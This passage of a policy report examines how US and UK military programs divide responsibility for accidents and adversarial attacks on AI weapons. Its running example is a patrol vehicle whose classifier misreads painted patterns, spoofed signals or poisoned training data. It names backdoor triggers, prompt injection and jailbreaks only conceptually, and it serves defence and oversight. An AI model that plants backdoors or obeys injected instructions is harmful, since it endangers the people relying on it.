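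Kapusta and colleagues give a hypothetical case to explain why they want one framework for accidents and attacks. A penetration testing team approves a robot after looking for familiar software weaknesses, but never tries a manipulated input. A safety board also approves the robot after confirming that its mechanical parts are reliable, without realizing that an adversarial patch could make it move dangerously.

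### Nuclear weapon surety

The United States has long analyzed accident and attack together for nuclear weapons, under the name "surety". The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) repeats the four standards on which the Pentagon's program rests. There must be positive measures to:

- keep a weapon in an accident from producing a nuclear yield;
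- prevent anyone from deliberately arming, launching or releasing a weapon without orders;
- prevent inadvertent arming, launch or release;
- keep the weapons adequately secure.

The same program thus covers both sabotage and software error. The Air Force has three types of software checks, the most demanding of which is nuclear safety cross-check analysis. In this analysis, an organization that is technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer looks for malicious code as well as mistakes. It writes its own test requirements with sabotage in mind, obtains its own tools and keeps its findings from the developer. The Air Force standard MIL-STD-1822A states that the purpose is to ensure that the software cannot contribute in any way to a nuclear safety violation.

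The Department of Defense suggests this analysis as one of several test tasks in an appendix to its safety standard, MIL-STD-882E. The appendix gives only the name, so a reader has to know the nuclear rules to see that the analysis includes a search for sabotage. Still, the standard's guidance already allows for a test aimed at hostile acts.

For the patrol vehicle, an independent team could prepare painted patterns and possible backdoor triggers and keep them from the developers and the labeling contractor. An insider who didn't know the tests would find it harder to plant a backdoor and make sure that the model still passed, though the team would still have to guess the trigger.

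Under the nuclear rules on consent, the signals that ready a weapon must begin with a deliberate act by an authorized person. The patrol vehicle's gun, however, fires unless the operator objects. If the army applied the nuclear principle to the gun, it would not treat the operator's silence as permission.

The Air Force's requirements for code don't work well for trained models. The Air Force wants source code that its checkers can understand and easily audit, including code that another program generated. It also counts data files as software if they affect what the weapon does, so a trained model's weights would probably qualify. But an auditor could read every weight without learning how the model will label a painted truck.

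Nuclear programs are also supposed to minimize changes to the components that handle critical signals. That suits a weapon whose software has a fixed, narrow job, but a classifier that faces an inventive opponent may need retraining several times a year. The country has only a few types of nuclear weapon, but an independent organization that repeated the full analysis for every version of every cheap drone would need far more specialists than the military is likely to have.

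### Civil airworthiness security

Civil aviation initially separated safety and security more sharply. Wipf (2020), in *Safety Versus Security in Aviation*, attributes this partly to the International Civil Aviation Organization, which defines security as protection against "unlawful interference" and safety as control of the risks of aviation activities. Police and airports handle security, while airlines and air traffic services handle safety.

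Wipf's example is a rescue helicopter that flies through cloud, navigating only by satellite signals. A traditional safety assessment considers technical failures and how well the crew copes with them. It omits jamming and false signals, although these could leave the crew just as lost. Wipf rates the crew's chance of noticing an attack as high for jamming but low for false signals.

Two matching 2014 standards for aircraft certification, DO-326A in the United States and ED-202A in Europe, connect safety and security analysis. They cover "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction", such as malware or an intruder on an aircraft's network. Safety engineers first work out which failures would endanger the aircraft and how severe each would be. Security engineers then assess whether someone with unauthorized electronic access could cause those failures and how well the protections would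 prevent that. Their results go back into the safety assessment, because a protection can fail or create hazards of its own.

The shared list is the most useful feature for weapons. Security engineers don't use a separate severity scale, so neither group can rate a fatal failure as minor just because it does little damage to a mission or a network. A weapon program could do the same by giving its security engineers the hazard "the gun fires on a friendly vehicle" and asking how an opponent might cause it. Each group could keep its own methods for estimating likelihood.

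The scope of the aviation standards carries over less well. They exclude physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming, so a painted pattern would fall outside them. A false navigation signal is a borderline case because it is electronic and unauthorized but arrives through an antenna meant to receive outside signals. Only the rules on protecting the development process could cover tampering with training pictures. A program that copied the standards unchanged would analyze the patrol vehicle's network well but would leave out almost all analysis of its camera.

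### The case against a single discipline

The first objection to analyzing accident and attack together concerns evidence. Blokland and Reniers (2020), in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, argue that security needs tools other than statistics, such as game theory, because attackers keep inventing new tactics. In civil aviation, for example, Wipf noted in 2020 that elaborate attacks on navigation signals were rare, and suggested that attackers needed the signals too. Within a few years, airline crews near war zones were regularly reporting false signals.

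Wipf nevertheless thinks that game theory could unite the two fields by treating safety as a game without an opponent and security as a game with one. The idea is elegant but gives safety engineers little new, because for a hazard such as mud the game reduces to the statistics they already use.

Secrecy is a more practical obstacle. Safety engineers want crews, mechanics and people on other programs to know about a hazard so that they can avoid it. Security engineers want as few people as possible to know about a weakness that can still be exploited. If a hazard record described exactly which pattern fools the gun, an attacker could use it as instructions. A program can record openly that some markings may cause a wrong label and restrict the pattern itself to a classified annex. Crews would then know to be careful but not what to look for, which is worse for safety than showing them a photograph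 of the pattern.

The two fields also work at different speeds, because safety engineers build up evidence about a stable design over years, while a security team may need to respond to a new attack within days. In *Security Informed Safety*, Netkachova and Bloomfield support joint work and hold that a system that isn't secure isn't safe, but they acknowledge that cyber threats greatly change the traditional pace of engineering.

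Safety and security professionals also have different expertise. In *Divergence of Safety and Security* (2020), Brooks and Coole compared what the two professions need to know and found common ground only at an abstract level, in risk management and control. However, they studied workplace safety and corporate security, which are further apart than two groups of engineers working on one weapon. In *Security and Safety Culture—Dual or Distinct Phenomena?* (2020), Jore studied the aftermath of the 2013 terrorist attack on the In Amenas gas plant in Algeria, which killed 40 people. Investigators told the oil company Statoil to build a security culture distinct from its safety culture. Jore concluded that the two should be understood separately but not kept apart in practice.

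Differences in statistics, secrecy and training are good reasons to use different specialists and different ways of estimating likelihood for accidents and attacks. Both analyses can still use the same list of losses, because these differences don't change what happens to the friendly crew.

### Measures that conflict

Joint analysis matters most where a good safety measure gives an opponent a way to attack, or a good security measure weakens the safety case. MIL-STD-882E's advice that disciplines coordinate is meant to address such conflicts, but engineers can only coordinate on the ones they have noticed.

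Shutting down is a common example of a safety measure that an attacker can exploit. Safety engineers might lock the patrol vehicle's gun whenever its sensors disagree, which would prevent many mistaken shots. An opponent who learned this could broadcast a false position just before an attack, making the sensors disagree and leaving the crew without a working gun. The nuclear rules carry a similar risk, since a nuclear weapon system should put the weapon into a safe state when it detects certain failures. That is sensible when an unwanted detonation is by far the worst outcome, but for a crew under fire, a disabled gun can be as deadly as a mistaken shot.

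Shutdowns can also help the defender. In 2017 intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They apparently made a mistake, and the controllers detected a fault and stopped the plant. The investigation exposed the intrusion. But if the intruders had only wanted to halt production, the shutdown would have achieved their goal.

Ross and colleagues call for systems that detect a dangerous state and move to a safe one, but they allow operation to continue in a less secure state if other needs require it. For the patrol vehicle, that might mean switching off automatic fire and letting the crew aim and shoot by hand. An opponent could still force the change, but would gain much less from it.

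The stop button raises a smaller version of the same problem. Security engineers may want the operator to log in, so that an intruder can't send false stop commands. Safety engineers want anyone nearby to be able to stop the gun at once. A physical switch inside the vehicle would satisfy both, because an intruder on the network couldn't reach it and a crew member wouldn't need a password.

Safety and security are harder to reconcile when a model has to be retrained. Suppose a unit discovers a painted pattern that makes the classifier label friendly trucks "enemy". Security engineers will want to retrain the model and send it to every vehicle within days. But the new model may be worse at handling mud, and the evidence engineers collected about the old one no longer applies. The Air Force's lightest form of nuclear software checking is only for updates that leave the nuclear code alone. A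 similar check wouldn't work for a retrained classifier, because engineers can't assume that any part of it is unchanged.

The army can leave crews exposed to a known attack until full testing is done, or give them a model that nobody has properly tested. It is usually better to restrict the gun first, for example by requiring the operator to approve each shot, and to retrain the model while the restriction protects other friendly vehicles. The testers can also keep a fixed set of muddy, painted and ordinary trucks and test every new version on them. This would not replace the lost evidence, but it could show within a day whether the fix for painted trucks had made the classifier worse on muddy ones.

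## Who has been made responsible in US policy and in programs

When an army learns that a painted pattern fools the classifier on its patrol vehicles, someone has to decide whether crews may keep using the vehicles' guns and when a retrained classifier is good enough to replace the old one. US policy spreads such decisions across many officials. The main policy on autonomous weapons treats enemy deception as one of several causes of failure and makes the heads of the military services responsible for ensuring that AI can withstand it. The policy does not assign this work to either safety engineers or security engineers, and there is little public evidence of how programs have divided it.

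### Enemy action as a cause of failure

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, covers both weapons that can select targets themselves and weapons that engage targets an operator has chosen. The department defines a failure as an actual or perceived loss of intended function, or an inability to perform as intended or designed. The possible causes it lists include malfunctions, human error and coding errors, as well as "enemy cyber-attacks or infiltration into the industrial supply chain, jamming, spoofing, decoys" and other enemy actions.

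Human Rights Watch (2023) found that this list repeats one from the directive's first edition, issued in November 2012. The department therefore counted enemy action among the causes of failure in autonomous weapons in 2012, but revision E of its safety standard, issued the same year, did not mention an enemy.

All four causes of the patrol vehicle's wrong label fit the definition. The mud is an unanticipated situation on the battlefield, the paint is an enemy action, and the false position signal is spoofing. The mislabeled pictures are human error if a tired contractor was responsible, and supply chain infiltration if an opponent was. Engineers can record a failure even if they can't tell which of these happened.

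The directive also specifies whose intention counts, which MIL-STD-882E leaves open. The Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend" to target, so the opponent's intention is irrelevant. If a painted truck draws fire from the patrol vehicle, the shooting is an unintended engagement even though the opponent planned it.

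A contractor can't simply apply these definitions to the safety standard, because the department adopted them only for the purposes of the directive. The directive's rules for reviewing new weapons provide a stronger link. Before development begins, senior officials must verify that a weapon's design, "including system safety, anti-tamper mechanisms, and cybersecurity", minimizes the probability and consequences of failures. System safety is thus one means of preventing failures, including those that an enemy causes. This is probably the best support in US policy for including the opponent in the hazard analysis. However, the clause also names cybersecurity, so it could be read as making each discipline responsible only for its own share of the failures.

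Failure under the directive is also broader than mishap. It includes events that are not mishaps, such as a decoy drawing a missile into an empty field. The department limits the effect of this breadth by defining the goal as an acceptable level of unintended engagements, and adds that programs need not minimize risk by never engaging targets.

The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it doesn't cover everything that a deceived classifier could affect. The surveillance system that Green describes would probably fall outside it, even if a commander later orders a strike based on its labels. An opponent could cause the same deaths by fooling that system's model as by fooling the gun's.

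### Duties under the 2023 directive

The directive's duties that bear most on hostile manipulation belong to these officials:

| Official | Duty |
|---|---|
| Secretaries of the military departments, the head of Special Operations Command and directors of defense agencies | Design and test the weapons, and use AI that is resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing" |
| Under secretary for research and engineering | Oversee standards for developmental testing and safety certification, with particular attention to unintended engagements and interference by unauthorized parties |
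| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Evaluate the weapons under the office's oversight in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action |
| Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer | Monitor the AI in these weapons and their cybersecurity, and issue guidance on testing the AI |
| Combatant commanders | Use the weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing and approval |

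The first row contains the clearest assignment of responsibility for hostile manipulation in US policy. It binds the services and names adversarial attacks. But the Department of Defense sets no measure of resilience in the directive, such as the share of attacks a classifier must withstand or the kinds of attack that testers must try. A service secretary must also delegate the work to a program office, where someone must choose the engineers.

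That person would get inconsistent guidance from the directive about which rules apply. In its general policy, the department calls for system safety, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity under both MIL-STD-882E and its cybersecurity instruction, DoDI 8500.01, without saying which document covers which task. In the list of the services' duties, it puts software safety and anti-tamper mechanisms under MIL-STD-882E and cybersecurity under DoDI 8500.01. But MIL-STD-882E has no task for anti-tamper mechanisms, which are meant to stop an enemy from taking apart or copying a captured weapon. For the final review before fielding, the department still lists system safety among the things to check, but it cites DoDI 8500.01, the program protection instruction and a manual on military requirements, and omits MIL-STD-882E.

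These differences may just be loose drafting. Still, a safety engineer who wanted to avoid responsibility for the painted truck could cite the passage on fielding, and a security engineer could cite the one that puts anti-tamper work under the safety standard.

The department also separates the learned component from the rest of the weapon when it assigns the writing of requirements. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of the weapon that are not AI. For the AI, the under secretary works with the chief AI officer on requirements that implement the department's ethical principles. One of those principles is reliability, which includes testing the AI's safety and security within its defined uses. A requirement that the gun must not fire on friendly trucks with painted patterns could come from that principle, but an engineer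 might not think to look for it under ethics.

Testers have to show that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", so a weapon could pass without facing any altered inputs if nobody has written a requirement about them. The department also requires evidence that the weapon works against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures, which is a partial safeguard. A test director could use that broader clause to demand a test with a truck painted to fool the AI. The clause on cyber testing is less useful here because it concerns whether the weapon can survive in contested cyberspace.

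### Senior review and its exceptions

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. They check the plans to test the weapon against enemy action in the first review and the test results in the second. Of the officials involved, these reviewers are best placed to notice that safety and security engineers have each left the classifier to the other.

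The patrol vehicle is an autonomous weapon under the directive because its gun can select and engage a target without further operator input. The operator's chance to object makes it "operator-supervised" but doesn't take it out of the category. An army might still avoid the review, because the Department of Defense exempts operator-supervised weapons that protect crewed platforms from sudden or massed attacks, if they engage only materiel. A program could describe the gun as self-defense and argue that an enemy truck is materiel, though that argument is harder to defend when there are people inside the truck. An exempt weapon still needs the required testing and safety work, but no senior official outside the normal acquisition process has to review it.

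Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, considers the lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap. That disagreement could determine whether anyone outside the program checks the patrol vehicle's resistance to deception.

A modified weapon also needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, environment or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those that officials approved. A classifier retrained to resist a painted pattern might qualify because both its algorithm and the expected countermeasures have changed. The case for a new review is weaker when the enemy changes but the vehicle does not, because the text refers to modified versions and variants. However, the services must monitor whether changes in the environment call for more testing, so a new enemy pattern should at least lead to new tests.

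The directive also requires a program to show, before fielding, that it can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. After later changes, the program has to show that critical safety features still work. Both requirements apply to an urgent retraining, and the directive doesn't rank them.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver doesn't cover the rules on design and testing, so the directive still formally requires a waived weapon to be resilient to spoofing. In *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, the US Congress required the secretary of defense to notify it of such waivers. Lawmakers can therefore learn from a notice that officials skipped a review, but not whether anyone tested the weapon's classifier against spoofing with paint.

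### The order to update the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered a new edition of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until September 3, and required annual reviews after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary about the risks of a rapid update, asking how the department would protect American and allied troops if the new edition sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited human judgment.

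The 2023 edition was still the latest when Liang described the order that summer in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The department may have replaced it since the September deadline. The most relevant passages in any successor are the definition of failure and the services' duty to resist adversarial attacks. If the drafters limited the definition to malfunctions and errors, or dropped the duty, policy would lose its clearest link between accident and attack.

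The White House memorandum defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analyzing and recovering from "intentional or unintentional performance degradation" or data loss. The definition includes both technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks, so a team with that job could investigate the patrol vehicle's wrong label without first establishing a motive. However, the term appears only in the definitions, not in any of the unclassified orders. A classified annex may use it.

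The orders that do concern AI risk lean towards security. The secretary, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) had 120 days, until October 3, to develop a joint strategy for AI risk management. The strategy's stated purpose is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of critical AI systems. The secretary must also work through the NSA director to produce standard methods for testing national security AI. The NSA has expertise in codes and networks, but it is not an obvious source of expertise on how mud and paint affect a gun's classifier. The memorandum names no safety office for either task.

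It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. Those circumstances could include an opponent, but unlike the 2023 directive, the definition doesn't mention one, so a tester could satisfy it by testing only in conditions such as bad weather.

Another provision affects repairs after an attack. The president wants contracts to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer that discovers a dangerous pattern could not send a retrained classifier to the vehicles without that approval. This is reasonable, given how easily retraining can introduce other weaknesses, but it means that someone in the government has to be available to approve an urgent fix, and the memorandum doesn't designate anyone to do so.

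### Program managers, safety officials and cyber officials

Two Pentagon instructions from 2020 govern the work inside a program. DoDI 5000.88, on the engineering of defense systems, covers system safety and calls for the method in MIL-STD-882E. DoDI 5000.83 covers technology and program protection, including the security engineering that goes into a program protection plan. The office of the under secretary for research and engineering issued both. Both rely on the program manager and the lead systems engineer, so on paper the same two people oversee safety and security. Whether they connect the two in practice depends on how much they know about each subject and whether they ask both teams the same question.

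Safety and security also differ in who accepts the remaining risk. Under the department's long-standing safety rules, the program manager may accept a Medium or Low risk. A Serious risk goes to the program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, and a High risk goes to the service's top acquisition official. (In late 2025 the department began to replace program executive officers with "portfolio acquisition executives", so titles may vary.) Representatives of the troops who will use the weapon must agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk.

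Under this ladder, the engineers who choose the causal factors also influence who has to accept the risk. In the invented example of the patrol vehicle, accidental errors alone gave a Serious risk, which the program executive officer can accept. Including a 5% chance of meeting a manipulated scene raised the risk to High, which sends the decision to the service's top acquisition official. Staff who are in a hurry therefore have a reason to leave the opponent out of the analysis, even if nobody acts in bad faith.

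Cybersecurity has a separate decision-maker, the authorizing official, who judges whether the risk of operating a system is acceptable and grants or refuses an authorization to operate. This official would expect to hear about an unprotected update port or a stolen password, but might never hear about a pattern on the side of a truck, because it involves no network and no unauthorized access. The official might not hear about the false position signal either, if the program considers the receiver a sensor and not part of an information system.

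The department has been trying to make cyber decisions faster. In September 2025 it announced a new five-phase risk management process, running from design to operations, to replace one that officials considered slow and too dependent on checklists. Congress also wants faster decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes new mandatory timelines for authorizing officials who deal with cloud-hosted software. The patrol vehicle's classifier runs on board, but its developers may well store and label the training pictures in a cloud service. Those officials would then have to judge the security of the training data on a deadline.

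Operational testers have newer rules that deal with AI directly. In December 2024 the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, one of a set that applies to the military's operational and live fire tests. Testers are outside the program's chain of command for safety and security, which makes them useful when neither team has taken responsibility for a problem. But they test late, usually after the program has chosen its model and data, and a bad result then leads to an argument about delay.

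The same office has much less capacity than it once did. According to Liang, the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut its funding by two thirds. An official may have a clear duty to test against enemy deception but lack the staff to calculate a pattern for each new classifier.

### Section 1512 and the security of military AI

Congress gave the department a more specific task in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defense authorization act that became law on December 18, 2025. The secretary had 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI and machine learning. The policy must cover the whole life of a system and include standards for governance, testing, auditing and monitoring, as well as training requirements for staff.

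The law lists threats that the policy has to address:

- model serialization attacks, which hide harmful code in the file that stores a model;
- tampering with a model;
- leaks of data;
- adversarial prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a language model reads;
- model extraction, or copying a model by studying its outputs;
- jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its restrictions;
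- attacks through the supply chain.

This list suits office chatbots better than weapons, because prompt injection and jailbreaks mostly concern language models, and it doesn't name adversarial examples, sensor spoofing or data poisoning. The word "including" before the list leaves room for other threats. Poisoned images from a supplier would count as a supply chain attack, and Congress separately requires standards for resilience against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". A careful drafter could bring the painted truck under that phrase, but "unauthorized" is an odd word for the most common form of battlefield deception, since an enemy doesn't need authorization to paint its own truck.

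Lawmakers also suggested that responsibility belonged to cybersecurity by making this a cybersecurity policy. They did not mention system safety, hazards or mishaps. A policy that followed the text closely could thoroughly protect the classifier's files without addressing how the classifier responds to an unfamiliar pattern.

The secretary also had to review the department's existing practices and report to the House and Senate armed services committees by August 31, 2026. The report must identify gaps in protection against threats specific to AI, assess the risks from unauthorized software and foreign models, and recommend improvements. Identifying these gaps could bring the classifier's weakness to the committees' attention. The law doesn't require the report or the policy to be published, so the absence of public copies would not show whether the department met its deadlines.

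The Congressional Research Service reports that Section 1515 of the act also requires the department to include AI in its cybersecurity training. Safety engineers may receive that training as department employees, but it would teach them to protect passwords and data, and probably not how to account for an adversarial painted pattern in a hazard analysis.

### Proposals for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities

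In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed a program that is the most direct attempt so far to handle accidents and attacks in one system. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes it as a central program to report, track, analyze and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. A "covered AI incident" would be an event in which an AI system causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits, or materially degrades in performance. A "covered AI vulnerability" would be an exploitable weakness or systemic issue that could affect the mission, compromise integrity, create safety risks, or lead to unauthorized behavior.

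The two definitions fit the patrol vehicle well. The death of the friendly crew would be an incident whether mud or paint caused it. The classifier's sensitivity to odd patterns would be a vulnerability as soon as someone noticed it, even before anyone died, and the phrase "safety risks" would make it hard for a security office to dismiss the problem as another team's responsibility. The secretary would designate one official to manage both kinds of report. The term "unintended harm" again leaves open whose intention counts, but a shooting excluded on that ground would probably still qualify as degraded performance.

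Members of the armed forces, civilian employees and contractors at any tier could all make protected reports. This could help with the painted truck, since a mechanic or a labeling contractor may notice a problem long before an engineer does. The government could not punish a contractor "on the basis of that report alone", but it could still act on a report combined with something else. Wiley's lawyers expect that companies may become more reluctant to share unfinished models with the military.

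The House Armed Services Committee put the program in the cybersecurity part of its draft, as Section 1501. If it became law there, the designated official might well come from a cyber office and would have to learn to take a report that a system missed a friendly truck as seriously as a report of an intruder.

The Senate committee's draft, by contrast, would create a repository of data on system failures, unintended behavior and near misses, according to Liang. It would write the 2023 directive's review process into law and make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that weapons work against adaptive adversaries. The directive gives the director the weaker role of evaluating whether a weapon has met the standards. Under the draft, weapons would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. Investigators could use these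 records to find out whether a classifier's images showed mud or a calculated pattern, provided that the weapon kept the original images and not just the label.

A repository of near misses would also make probabilities somewhat easier to estimate. If crews reported every time the classifier labeled a friendly truck as an enemy and the operator stopped the gun, engineers would have far more data than they could get from fatal shootings. They would still have little data on attacks that an opponent was holding back.

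These were still proposals in the fall of 2026. Cooper and Burke (2026) recorded in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the full House and the Senate committee had passed their versions of the bill by mid-October. The House text on autonomous weapons was shorter than the Senate's and left more to the Pentagon. Until both chambers agree on one version and the president signs it, neither the reporting program nor the repository creates a duty for anyone.

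### The renamed AI office

The directive gives several duties to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, whose office became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026, after a presidential order that federal agencies replace the term "artificial intelligence" in their official language. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), which carries the announcement, reports that programs, solicitations and partnerships will continue without interruption. "Department of War" is the administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense.

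The change of terminology does not alter existing AI regulations, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). The office's duties to monitor AI in weapons, advise the secretary and issue guidance on testing should therefore continue under the new name, and no announced change assigns them to another office.

Outsiders now have more trouble seeing who carries out these responsibilities. The office's website now names only its head, Cameron Stanley, and its principal deputy, Andy Mapes. An anonymous source told Vincent that several other senior posts were empty and that the director of the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for command and targeting data, had left. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs the system. None of this shows that anyone has neglected to test learned components, but an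 engineer on a weapon program who needs guidance on painted patterns, or a contractor who wants to report one, no longer has a public list of people to call.

The announcement describes the office's job as getting AI tools to troops "at speed and scale". The same office monitors the AI in weapons and writes guidance on how to test it. An organization can do both, but the people who find that a classifier is easy to fool would report to leaders whose success depends on fielding it.

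### The United Kingdom

Britain's Ministry of Defence published a single policy for military AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. Its first part is a directive that ministry staff must follow. The directive covers safety and security together as aspects of dependable AI, and requires parts of the ministry to name senior officers who answer for responsible use. People on a British project can therefore take a question about a painted truck to a named officer, who is less senior than an American service secretary.

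For safety, contractors work under the British Defence Standard 00-56 where their contracts require it. Its definition of an accident also relies on the word "unintended", so it has the same ambiguity about whose intention matters. The main difference is that the contractor has to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A contractor who claims that a classifier recognizes friendly vehicles in war has to describe that environment, and a reviewer can ask whether the description includes an enemy. In an American hazard log, the same omission may not be visible. The advantage depends on the reviewer, however, because a safety case can also omit adversarial paint if nobody raises the subject.

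### What programs have done

There is much less evidence about actual programs than about written policy. The clearest sign that American safety engineers have considered hostile manipulation is Green's list of causal factors, which came from a conference talk and did not assign responsibility to anyone.

The rest of the talk suggests that the idea was still far from established in 2023. Green listed the duties of a Navy safety team, which manages the hazard-tracking system, chairs the safety working group, sits on the board that controls design changes and takes the program through the Navy's weapon safety reviews. The list, which he described as incomplete, doesn't mention threat intelligence or security engineers. He put what a malicious adversary could do to a learned component on a separate list of "other issues related to safety", along with privacy and fairness.

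The remedies he took from the work of Bonnie Johnson, of the Naval Postgraduate School, also suit accidents better than attacks. They include better training data, safety margins, a way for people to override the system, and a model that detects when its output is uncertain and warns the operator. Such a warning could help when mud makes a truck hard to classify. It could fail completely against a deliberately computed pattern, because an attacker can look for one that makes the model both wrong and confident.

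Green did describe possible new analyses that would cover more, such as a hazard assessment of the training data and a study of how data can fail. Engineers who did these might find the mislabeled pictures before the vehicle reached a unit. He also listed the safety workforce's lack of understanding of AI as a difficulty. That may be a bigger obstacle than any wording in the standard, because an engineer who has never heard of adversarial examples won't record them in a hazard log.

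The Navy has begun to develop a method. In 2022 Bruce Nagy, of the naval weapons center at China Lake, California, wrote fourteen level-of-rigor tasks for AI, with sponsorship from the Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity. As Green summarizes them, they cover requirements, architecture, algorithm design, code and testing. The more confidence a program needs in the AI, the more of the tasks it performs, and each task gives developers questions for judging whether the function is safe and reliable. The tasks are guidelines, but the sponsor's role in Navy weapon safety gives them some weight, and a program could make them binding by writing them into a contract. Nagy's worked example is a pair of robots that deliver packages, along with software that plans their routes, which is an easy test for a method that would have to deal with an enemy. The corresponding AI criteria for revision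 F were unfinished when Green spoke.

Army aviation has adapted its own risk assessment to AI, in work at the Aviation and Missile Command that Mutuel described in 2024. The work concerns the safety certification of mission software, so the people who already decide whether aircraft software is safe also assess the AI. Of the service efforts, this one is closest to a real approval process. It does not bind the Navy or the Air Force, and the published description of the adapted criteria does not show that any classifier has been judged against them.

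Two other documents are advisory. The Pentagon's 2021 guide to safety precepts for unmanned systems offers design principles that a program may adopt or adjust. The National Academies' 2023 review of Air Force testing, which includes the chapter on technical risks, recommended that the service choose a senior leader to champion AI testing. That leader could have settled disputes over who should build and drive the painted truck.

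To learn whether a program has made anyone responsible for adversarial manipulation, outsiders would need to see a hazard record that lists an opponent as a causal factor, a test report on altered inputs, and the signature of the official who accepted the remaining risk. Programs rarely publish any of these. Hazard logs may contain contractors' proprietary information and details that an enemy could use. Wiley's lawyers noted in June 2026 that no federal program comprehensively tracked AI incidents or vulnerabilities, so outsiders had no central record to use instead. They therefore usually can't tell whether a program has assigned the problem carefully and kept the records private or has assigned it to nobody.
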